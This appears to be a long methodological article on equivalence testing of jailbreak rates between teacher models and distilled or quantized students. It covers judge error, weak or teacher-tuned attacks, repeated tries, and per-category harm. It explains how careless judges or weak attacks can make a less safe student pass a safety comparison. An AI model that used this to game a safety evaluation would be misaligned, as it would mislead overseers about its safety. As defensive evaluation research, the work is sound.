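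A developer should use the same method to estimate the jailbreak rate of both models. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three in comparisons can lead to incoherent assessments. For example, the rule would assign a rate of 1% to a student with 0 jailbreaks in 300, while a teacher with 2 in 300 would get its observed rate of 0.67%. The student would look worse despite having fewer jailbreaks.

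All these limits assume independent prompts. A run with no jailbreaks gives no information about how strongly results cluster, so the developer has to assume a design effect based on earlier tests. With the earlier figure of 3.7, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 81 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.6%.

### What zero jailbreaks cannot establish

A developer cannot test a ratio margin if neither model is jailbroken. The observed ratio is 0/0, and the formula for its standard error also divides by zero. Even the score interval that Fagerland and colleagues recommend for ratios doesn't solve this, because its upper limit is infinite whenever the comparison group has no events. If the teacher's true rate were one in a billion and the student's one in a thousand, a millionfold difference, both would probably still get through 300 prompts without a jailbreak.

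When neither model has any jailbreaks, the ratio of their jailbreak rates is zero divided by zero. Some software avoids this by adding half a jailbreak to each model's count. With 300 prompts, this gives a 90% interval for the ratio of about 0.04 to 27. Using 10,000 prompts barely changes the interval, because its width comes from the added halves. To pass a ratio margin of 1.5 with separate samples, even two models with equal counts would need about 33 jailbreaks each.

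Zero jailbreaks in both models is also weak evidence when the attacks are weak. The rule of three bounds the jailbreak rate only for requests like those in the test. DeepSeek-R1 had no failures on roughly 460 risky questions in Chinese, which puts its rate on such questions below about 0.7%, but that bound did not hold for the English HarmBench prompts mentioned earlier. A student could match this teacher perfectly on the Chinese questions even if it had lost all resistance to stronger attacks.

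### How often each method errs

Tango simulated how often tests pass a treatment that is exactly one margin worse, the error that matters most for a safety claim. With a 10-point margin and 30 to 80 pairs, two Wald-type tests at a nominal 5% level wrongly passed the treatment up to 18.7% of the time. The score test did so 3.6% to 5.3% of the time. The Wald-type tests did worst when all the discordant pairs went against the new treatment, as would happen to a student if its teacher were never jailbroken. The simulation slightly favoured the Wald-type tests because Tango replaced samples that had no discordant pairs with ones that had two.

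Newcombe measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true difference, at 9,100 combinations of rates and sample sizes up to 100. Nominal 90% Wald intervals contained the true difference only 81% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst case. Newcombe's recommended paired interval averaged 93% coverage, with a minimum of 86%. The worst Wald figures exaggerate the danger for equivalence testing because they come from zero-width intervals that miss a tiny true difference, and missing a difference of 0.01 points would not make an unsafe student pass.

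Newcombe also tried samples of 1,000 to 100,000 pairs with between 0.5 and 50 expected discordant pairs. The coverage of 95% Wald intervals still fell as low as 40%. A large benchmark therefore does not prevent poor coverage if the two models' results differ on almost none of its items. For the same reason, the finding by Fagerland and colleagues that Wald intervals become acceptable at about 100 per sample gives little reassurance when jailbreaks are rare.

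*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises the use in language model evaluation of intervals based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent scores are approximately normal. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, these nominal 95% intervals for one model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one did well. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size tested.

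Their main simulations drew true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1, so only about one in twenty was below 5%, the range where jailbreak rates for well-defended models lie. In further simulations with mostly strong or mostly weak models, the Bayesian intervals generally performed at least as well as the normal-approximation intervals, and often better.

For comparing two models on little data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval with a flat prior on each rate. If neither model has a jailbreak in 100 prompts, the interval's 95% upper limit for the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, below the 2.6 from Newcombe's method. The Bayesian limit is more lenient because, under the flat prior, the teacher's own rate is probably around 1%, which leaves less room for the student to be worse. The exact bound is better for a developer who wants to limit wrong passes.

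### Choosing a method by the number of events

Bowyer and colleagues decline to set a minimum number of questions for the normal approximation to be reliable. The number of events is a better guide than the number of prompts. If both models answered the same prompts, the events are the discordant prompts, which jailbreak one model but not the other. If the models answered separate samples, the events are the total jailbreaks across both models, or the total refusals if nearly every attack succeeds.

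| Events | Method |
|---|---|
| 0 | Exact bound, about 3/n |
| 1 to about 40 | Tango's test for the same prompts, Farrington and Manning's test or Newcombe's interval for separate ones |
| More than about 40 | Any of these, or the Wald formulas |

The boundary at 40 is a rule of thumb based on the running example, and the Wald formulas are still slightly lenient above it if nearly all the events count against the student. Score tests work with large counts too, and free software such as CRAN's *Package 'ratesci'* (2026) computes score intervals for both paired and separate data. The developer won't know the count until the test is over, so the plan should state the whole rule rather than a single method.

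## Can a faulty judge or a weak attack make two models look alike?

Careless measurement can help a developer pass an equivalence test, because errors can hide a large difference between the models. In an ordinary significance test, the same errors usually work against the researcher, who hopes to find a difference. A judge that labelled every answer as a refusal would give both teacher and student a jailbreak rate of 0%, and with enough prompts the student would pass at any margin. Real judges are more accurate than this, but milder faults in the judge or the attack have a similar effect and are harder to notice.

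### How judge errors shrink a difference

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge labels harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful by mistake. If a model's true jailbreak rate is p, the judge will on average report

judged rate = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p.

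Suppose the judge has the same error rates on both models. When the developer subtracts one judged rate from the other, the FPR at the front cancels, which leaves

judged difference = (TPR − FPR) · true difference.

A judge with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 5% multiplies the true difference between two models by 0.65. If the teacher truly fulfils 4% of harmful requests and the student 8%, the judged rates are 7.6% and 10.2%. The true difference of 4 points shrinks to 2.6, which is inside a 3-point margin. A 3-point margin on the judged rates is therefore equivalent to a margin of 3/0.65, or 4.6 points, on the true rates.

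Judge errors also add noise, which makes the test harder to pass. Suppose 2% of the prompts jailbreak both models, 6% only the student and 2% only the teacher. A perfect judge would find that the two models differ on 8% of the prompts. The faulty judge finds that they differ on about 15%, if its errors on the two answers to a prompt are independent, and the extra disagreement widens the confidence interval. The table shows how often this student, which is 4 points worse than its teacher, passes a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

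| Prompts | Perfect judge | TPR 70%, FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 10,000 | almost never | 27% |
| 100,000 | almost never | 95% |

More prompts normally protect against wrong passes. Here they cause them, because the interval becomes narrower around the wrong value.

Some judges in current use are worse than this one. The automated judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) had the best balance of errors among the candidates tested, yet it missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It therefore multiplies the true difference between two models by 0.836 − 0.379, or about 0.46, so a student 6 points worse than its teacher would appear 2.7 points worse. The benchmark's developers accepted many false alarms to keep missed hazards rare. That trade-off makes sense for screening individual answers, but in a comparison each percentage point of false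 alarms shrinks the measured difference as much as a percentage point of misses.

### When the judge errs differently on each model

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison of jailbreak rates is meaningful when the rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would break the first condition, however many patients took part. A judge whose error rates differ between models breaks the second condition.

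In their example, two systems each fulfil half of the harmful requests, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it reports a jailbreak rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. To produce these rates, it must catch 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flag 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A judge can therefore be equally accurate on two models and still understate one's jailbreak rate while overstating the other's.

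Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose again that the true harmful rates are 4% for the teacher and 8% for the student, but that the student's answers are shorter and less coherent. The judge still has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 5% on the teacher, but on the student its TPR falls to 50% and its FPR to 4%. The judged rates are then 7.6% and 7.7%, so the 4-point difference almost disappears. The lower FPR accounts for more than a third of the reduction in the student's judged rate caused by these changes, because it applies to the 92% of the student's answers that are harmless.

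It is hard to predict whether a student's style will make it look more or less safe to the judge. A judge looking for detailed instructions might fail to flag a terse harmful answer that would still work. But Chouldechova and colleagues cite one study in which measured jailbreak rates fell as answers grew longer, and another in which a judge counted answers as harmful when they contained only a special marker. Either effect could make a terse or garbled student look less safe than it is.

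In their multilingual study, Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, by having Claude Haiku 4.5 label 3,150 answers from the Llama model. The shares that the two judges labeled unsafe differed by 1.9 points, more than the 1.4-point rise that followed distillation. GPT-4o chose "invalid" more often and "unsafe" less often than Claude did. A developer should report invalid answers separately so that readers can see whether jailbreaks might be among them.

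A judge can treat even closely related models differently. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two popular judges on more than 5 million answers from 25 models. The judges' jailbreak rates differed by up to 24 points depending on the model, and this gap varied clearly among four models derived from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

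Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge's errors made the difference look larger here, but errors of the same size in the other direction would have hidden a difference.

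### Correcting the rates with human labels

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the judged rate can be turned around:

true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. In the first example, it recovers the true rates of (7.6 − 5)/0.65 = 4% for the teacher and (10.2 − 5)/0.65 = 8% for the student. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the TPR and FPR from a sample of answers that people have also labelled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval.

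When the error rates are the same for both models, the corrected difference is simply the judged difference d divided by J, where J = TPR − FPR. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives its standard error:

SE² = SE_d²/J² + d² · ( TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ) / J⁴.

Here SE_d is the paired standard error of the judged difference, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled harmful and harmless answers. With 10,000 prompts and 200 human labels of each kind, the standard error rises from 0.38 to 0.63 points. The corrected difference is 4.0 points, with a 90% interval from about 3.0 to 5.0, so the student now fails at a margin of 3. The correction removes the bias but does not recover the lost precision, since a perfect judge would have given a standard error of 0.28 points.

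Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between the models. Fiedler had judges assess two models' reasoning on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33.0 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma (J was about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen), so Qwen's error rates didn't apply to Gemma.

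The developer should therefore measure the judge's errors separately on teacher and student, which takes many more labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of one model's corrected rate as

( r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / J²,

where r is the judged rate, p the corrected one and n the number of prompts. When jailbreaks are rare, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is close to 1, so the uncertainty about the FPR dominates. With 200 labels of each kind for each model, the labels alone contribute a standard error of 3.2 points to the difference. A student exactly as safe as its teacher would then pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin only about a quarter of the time. With 5,000 harmless answers labelled for each model instead of 200, the labels contribute only about 0.8 points.

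People can label fewer answers if they read every answer that the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. With 10,000 prompts, the judge in the first example flags 760 of the teacher's answers and 1,020 of the student's. People would label all of these and 1,000 unflagged answers from each model, or about 3,800 in total. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.63 points, and the developer doesn't have to assume anything about the judge's error rates.

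Fiedler prefers a related approach that starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge's labels only to reduce noise. On the biology questions, this approach correctly put Gemma ahead, but by around 14 points instead of 4.8. No correction is very reliable when the judge is this poor, so the developer should find a better one.

Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a judge that fails badly on a new model, but too small to correct a difference of a few points. In the first example, 100 random answers from the student would include only about 8 harmful ones.

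Human labels contain errors too. Chang and colleagues had two people label 1,200 answers without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The human labels were still useful because the judge often missed refusals. Checking the judge against human labels lowered the models' estimated average rate of non-refusal on jailbreak prompts from 52.8% to 27.8%.

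### Prompts that miss the student's weaknesses

Even a perfect judge can't count harmful answers that the prompts never elicit. If an attack is too weak to work on either model, both refuse and the measured difference is zero. Prompts that aren't harmful cause the same problem, because both models answer them. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about using adult dating apps in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. If a fifth of the prompts show no difference between the models, a 4-point difference on the others becomes 3.2 points overall.

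Attacks developed on the teacher can make the student look safer than it is. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of their jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. Compared with the first model, the prompts succeeded about 7% less often on models from a different pretraining run on the same data, and about 8% less often on models trained on different data. If such prompts jailbroke the teacher 60% of the time, they would jailbreak an equally safe student about 55% of the time, so a student that was truly 5 percentage points worse could look equal. The models in this study were all the same size and had the same safety training, so the drop might be larger between a large teacher and a small student.

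The researchers chose the prompts using half of the first model's answers and used the other half to measure how often those prompts succeeded. Otherwise, prompts that had worked by luck would have made the first model look even more vulnerable. A developer who picks attacks because they worked on the teacher should likewise collect new answers from the teacher before comparing it with the student.

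A fairer test searches for attacks on each model separately, with the same effort, and then tries all of the attacks on both models. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) lists places to look for losses in a safety-trained student, including unsafe requests near the boundary of what a model should refuse and jailbreaks in several languages. An average over ordinary harmful prompts could miss losses in both areas.

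Technical mistakes can also weaken an attack on only one model. Beyer and colleagues found that an automated attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 91% of requests when a single whitespace token was handled correctly and 63% when it wasn't. A student from a different model family than its teacher needs its own input format, and an error in that format would make the student look safer than it is.

### One try or a hundred

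Most benchmarks ask each question once, but a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A difference that looks negligible on a single try can become very large.

| Tries per request | Teacher, 1% per try | Student, 2% per try | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
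| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 points |

This student could pass a single-try test with a 3-point margin, although a persistent user would succeed much more often with it than with the teacher. With 500 tries the two models look alike again, because almost every request succeeds on both. The developer should therefore choose a number of tries that matches how persistent real attackers are, and set a separate margin for the success rate over that many tries.

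The average success rate per try isn't enough to calculate how many requests will succeed at least once in many tries. Suppose the teacher always fulfils 2 of 100 requests and never fulfils the other 98, while the student has a 2% chance of fulfilling each request on each try. Both have a single-try rate of 2%, but after 100 tries at each request, the teacher has fulfilled 2 requests and the student about 87. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. At most sampling settings, about 20% of single tries succeeded, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

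The teacher and student therefore need the same number of tries, the same sampling settings and the same rule for counting a success. Published comparisons don't always match these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request and the older one on a single answer.

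Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the same formula, with the judge's false positive rate (FPR) in place of p. With an FPR of 5%, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tries, if the errors were independent. Both models would then score nearly 100% and look equally unsafe, however much they differed. Human reviewers can check the apparent successes, and the work is manageable because they can stop once they confirm one harmful answer to a request.

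### Would the evaluation have caught a worse student?

Drug regulators faced the same problem. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial without it will fail to show that a new drug is better than the control, but may lead researchers to conclude that a useless drug is no worse. Finding a difference is evidence that a trial had assay sensitivity, but a successful non-inferiority trial provides no such evidence.

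The guideline also describes how companies running non-inferiority trials have good reason to remove errors that add noise, which widen the confidence interval and make a pass less likely. They have less reason to remove errors that shrink the measured difference between treatments, such as misclassified outcomes. A developer who wants a student to pass has the same incentives, because extra prompts will help a good student pass while a better judge might reveal that it is worse than its teacher.

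One solution in drug trials is to add a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the trial doesn't show a difference between the established drug and the placebo, its finding that the new drug is no worse than the established one means little. For side effects, the FDA's guideline recommends a control drug known to cause the side effect in question. Since a jailbreak is a kind of side effect, the closest equivalent is a student deliberately made less safe. The developer puts this positive control through the same prompts, attacks, judge and statistical test as the real student. If the less safe student passes, the real student's pass is not evidence of safety.

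The control shouldn't be too easy to detect. The damaged Qwen teacher's student had 60 jailbreaks against the ordinary student's 6, a difference almost any evaluation would detect. For each model family, Konig and colleagues trained five such students from increasingly damaged teachers and tested them all on the same prompts. A developer could train a similar series and use a student just outside the equivalence margin as the control.

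Mixing two students allows finer adjustment. Suppose the developer sends a random 7.5% of the prompts to the student that fulfils 60% of requests and the rest to the ordinary student, which fulfils 6%. If human labels confirm those rates, the mixture's jailbreak rate is about 4 points higher than the ordinary student's. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 5%, the evaluation would measure a difference of only about 2.6 points. With 10,000 prompts and the earlier standard error of 0.38, that difference is easily significant, so a developer who checked only for significance would be satisfied. But the 90% interval, about 2.0 to 3.2 points, excludes the known difference of 4, which shows that the evaluation understates differences.

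This control tests the judge much better than it tests the attack. A model that has lost most of its refusals will fulfil even plain requests, so weak attacks work on it as well as strong ones. To check the attacks, the developer needs a control with a narrower weakness, such as a model that refuses normally in English but not in another language. The people running the attacks and labelling the answers shouldn't know which model is the control. The FDA's guideline warns that assessors who know every patient is receiving a potentially active drug may record results as normal. Testers who expect every model to be safe could make the same mistake.

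## Can two models have the same rates and still differ in safety?

Two models can have identical jailbreak rates and fail on completely different requests. Suppose a teacher and its student each fulfil 40 of the same 1,000 harmful requests, with no overlap between the two sets of 40. The difference in rates is zero and its standard error is 0.89 points, so the 90% interval runs from about −1.5 to 1.5 points. The student passes an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, although it answers 40 harmful requests that its teacher refused. The test compares only totals, so the 40 jailbreaks that no longer work offset the 40 new ones.

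### Counting flips

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this cancellation in compressed language models by comparing models with their quantized copies on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The general idea is older. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites 2016 research on "churn" between retrained models. It also cites label loyalty, a 2021 measure for compressed copies of the language model BERT.

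It is surprising that the two directions balance, because on a question with four options a correct answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one correct option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between a model's top two options. The gap was smaller when the top option was wrong, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more often. In a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 5.0% of the correct answers changed and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. If such a model starts with 60% of its answers correct, it loses 3.0 points and regains about 1.8, assuming that a third of the changed wrong answers become right. Nearly 5% of its answers have switched between right and wrong, but its score falls by only about 1 point.

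Singh found the same pattern in the 1,707 published comparisons behind the planning tables. The median share of questions on which only one model was correct was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model's score was identical to the original's, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 questions on one academic subject, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly and 34 right that the original had missed, so McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1.

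The factor of five is partly due to the small size of many of the tests. If two equally accurate models disagree on 12% of 110 questions, chance alone makes their scores differ by 2.2 points or more about half the time. With 10,000 questions and the same 12% disagreement, the typical chance difference would be about 0.2 points, so the factor would be far larger. Studies should therefore report the disagreement rate itself alongside the net change, as Singh recommends.

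### Do refusals cancel too?

These figures all describe correct and incorrect answers. The arithmetic is the same for refusals, but equal changes in both directions are harder to reach when jailbreaks are rare. With a jailbreak rate of 4% on 1,000 prompts, the teacher refuses 960 requests and fulfils 40. For 20 to change in each direction, the student must refuse half of the requests that the teacher fulfilled and fulfil only about 2% of those it refused. This is possible if refusals are much more stable than harmful answers. *The Instability of Safety* reports a similar pattern in all four of its models, with less stable labels on the prompts that a model fulfilled more often. Distillation can still weaken refusals overall, as it did in many of the published comparisons, and then most changes go in one direction and few cancel out.

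Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-bit copy had the same jailbreak rate but failed on partly different requests. The study gave both models 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written for them. Each model continued into harmful content on 172 requests, but only 120 of these were the same, so 52 jailbreaks disappeared in the copy and 52 new ones appeared. The 90% interval for the difference in rates was −3.0 to 3.0 points, and the copy passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. These labels came from a language-model judge, and human labels on a subsample gave an interval too wide to pass. On 250 harmless prompts, the original alone refused 15 and the copy alone refused 14.

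When jailbreaks are rare, the share of flipped prompts can look reassuring even if the two models' jailbreaks overlap poorly. Two models with jailbreak rates of 4% can disagree on at most 8% of prompts, and they reach that limit only when no jailbreaks overlap, as in the opening example. The number of the student's jailbreaks that are new is more informative. For this reason, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses a one-way count. It reports the share of requests refused by the original model that the compressed model fulfils, so new refusals can't offset new jailbreaks. In the running example, the teacher refused 965 requests and the student fulfilled 25 of them, or 2.6%.

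A flip count still misses changes within a label. If the teacher gives a vague answer to a dangerous request and the student gives a detailed one, a judge that records only "jailbroken" or "not jailbroken" finds no flip.

### How often does the teacher disagree with itself?

Kübler and colleagues object to Dutta's measure because some answers flip even when the model is unchanged, as they found when they reran models or changed hardware. They also tried a fixed rule that treats 5% flips as a sign of damage. The rule flagged an 8-bit model with 8.7% flips but no measurable loss of accuracy, and it missed a larger model with 4.2% flips and a small but significant loss.

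A developer therefore needs a baseline, obtained by running the teacher twice on the same prompts with the settings that users will have. Let x_T and x_S be the probabilities that a given prompt jailbreaks the teacher and the student, and let σ_T² and σ_S² be the within-prompt variances, as before. If the runs are independent, the expected disagreement is

teacher against teacher: 2σ_T²

teacher against student: σ_T² + σ_S² + average of (x_S − x_T)².

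In the running example, the teacher's and student's variances add up to 0.024. If they are equal, two runs of the teacher disagree on 2.4% of the prompts, while the teacher and student disagree on 4.0%. The remaining 1.6 percentage points are a real difference in behaviour. They could come from 16 prompts that always jailbreak one model and never the other, or from 64 prompts on which the two models' jailbreak probabilities differ by 50 percentage points.

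The formula also shows why the student needs a second run. Kaya sampled several answers to each prompt. Two runs of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model disagreed on 15.1% of the prompts, while the original and its 4-bit copy disagreed on 18.1%. Nearly all of that 18.1% was noise, because the average variances, 0.075 for the original and 0.103 for the copy, add up to 17.8%. The extra 3 points therefore came mostly from the copy being less consistent, rather than from new behaviour. For the Llama model, two runs of the original disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts, and the original and its copy disagreed on 19.4%. The 52 jailbreaks that replaced 52 others may therefore be no more than a second sample from the original would have produced.

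A baseline measured at temperature 0 can be misleading. On Kaya's computer, rerunning the same model at this setting reproduced every reply exactly, which suggests a baseline of zero label changes. Yet an 8-bit copy of the Llama model changed the label on 10.1% of the prompts without significantly changing the rate. In *The Instability of Safety*, which used other software, some labels changed between runs at temperature 0, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

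Flip counts can't replace the comparison of rates either. A student that is 6 points more likely to comply with every prompt adds only 0.06², or about 0.4 points, to the disagreement. With enough prompts, an equivalence test on the rates would easily detect the 6-point difference.

Whether real flips matter depends on the use. A student that replaces 40 of its teacher's jailbreaks with 40 others does no more damage than the teacher if all jailbreaks are equally harmful, but some are worse than others. The change also matters to a developer who has spent months finding the teacher's weak points and building filters for them, because the filters would not cover the new ones.

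### When the harm moves to worse requests

In the invented example below, the teacher and the student each fulfil 40 of 1,000 harmful requests. The harm weights are the same ones used earlier to set margins, so one weapons answer counts as much as 100 insults.

| Category | Prompts | Teacher's jailbreaks | Student's jailbreaks | Teacher's harm | Student's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (weight 1) | 600 | 30 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
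| Fraud (weight 5) | 360 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Weapons (weight 100) | 40 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 476 |

The student does about six times as much harm. If these eight changes are the only discordant prompts, the 90% interval for the overall difference is −0.47 to 0.47 percentage points, so the student passes the equivalence test even with a margin of 0.5 points. A teacher-against-teacher baseline would not reveal the problem, because eight changes in 1,000 prompts is well within ordinary noise.

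One remedy is to multiply each prompt's result by its weight and run the equivalence test on harm instead of counts. By this measure, the student does 0.40 insults' worth more harm per request than the teacher, with a 90% interval from about 0.07 to 0.72. The earlier margins for the three categories allowed a total of 0.054, so the student clearly fails. This approach needs only one test, but the interval is rough because almost the whole result comes from four prompts, and the verdict depends on weights that people will dispute.

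Published totals can also hide changes that differ by language or type of risk. In the multilingual distillation study by Zhang and colleagues, the Llama student's overall jailbreak rate rose by 1.4 points over its starting checkpoint. The rate fell by 2 to 3 points in four of the ten languages and rose by 3.6 points in the group containing Arabic, Korean and Thai. The drops amount to fewer than ten prompts per language, so some may be due to chance. In the Chinese tests of DeepSeek's students, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals weakened most on discrimination, one of several themes among the 17 risk categories.

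Over-refusal can also change for one type of prompt and not another. The 4-bit Llama copy in Kaya's study refused ordinary harmless prompts about as often as the original, but its refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Averaging over several students can hide larger changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models before and after 4-bit quantization. The average over-refusal rate rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2.

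Each category also needs its own noise baseline. For one Llama model, *The Instability of Safety* sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the copyright requests had unstable labels, but none of the 15 self-harm requests did. Two flips on self-harm requests would therefore deserve a close look, even though ten on copyright requests may be noise.

### Testing every category

The developer can test each category against its own margin. The significance level each test needs depends on the claim. If the developer will call the student as safe as its teacher only when it passes in every category, each test can use the 5% level, as with the two one-sided tests in TOST.

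Requiring a student to pass in every category lowers the test's power. If a student is as safe as its teacher and has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent categories, it has only a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of passing all ten. To have an 80% chance overall, it needs a 97.8% chance in each. With 4% discordant prompts and a 2-point margin, that takes about 1,550 prompts per category, or 15,500 in all, compared with 860 for a single test of the overall rate. A developer can reduce the number of prompts needed by merging categories of similar severity before the test, or by declaring wider margins for mild harms.

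In the table's weapons category, which has too few prompts, the student fulfilled 4 of 40 requests and the teacher none. A one-sided McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.06, so a developer looking for significant losses would find none. The equivalence test correctly fails to show equivalence, because the student's true rate on such requests could be as high as 21%.

A developer may instead want to make a separate claim of equivalence for each category that passes, such as "as safe as the teacher on fraud and insults". Each of those claims can be wrong. If a student is exactly one margin worse in all ten categories, the chance that at least one passes by mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of categories, so each of ten tests runs at 0.5%. The critical value then rises from 1.645 to 2.576, and reaching 80% power in each category takes about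 1.7 times as many prompts.

Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of categories, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

| Category | Equivalence p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Claim under Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
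| Fraud | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.017 | Equivalent |
| Insults | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.025 | Equivalent |
| Weapons | 0.300 | 0.017 | 0.050 | Not shown |

The Bonferroni correction would have allowed the claim only for fraud. Another option is to fix the order in advance, starting with the most severe category, and test each at the full 5% until one fails. This suits a safety claim because a student that fails on weapons can't then pass on a less severe category such as politeness.

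When a developer is instead searching for a damaged category, each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of their three combined tests finds a loss, which can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%. One of these tests compares the strongest sign of a loss on any benchmark with the strongest sign that chance would produce across all the benchmarks. In their simulations, this test worked best when only one benchmark was affected, so it suits a developer who suspects that distillation has damaged a single type of refusal.

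### Equal on one measure, different on another

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first and test safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined this shortcut with 51 versions of six models, 45 of them compressed. Kadadekar measured quality mainly by BERTScore, which rates how closely a text matches a reference answer in meaning. In nine compressed versions, quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. All nine still showed this pattern after a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses.

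| Version | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 points | −61.8 points |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 points | −20.9 points |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 points | −15.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 points | −13.6 points |
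| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 points | −12.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.4 points | −12.3 points |

(GPTQ, AWQ and the codes beginning with Q are methods of quantization.)

Kadadekar ran no formal equivalence tests, and the 2-point limit applied only to losses in quality. Four of the nine versions gained more than 2 points, including the three with the largest drops in refusal, so they would have failed a two-sided test for equal quality. The other five changed by no more than 2 points in quality, yet their refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points. The study tested quantization, not distillation, on models with at most about 7 billion parameters, but it shows that equal quality does not guarantee equal safety.

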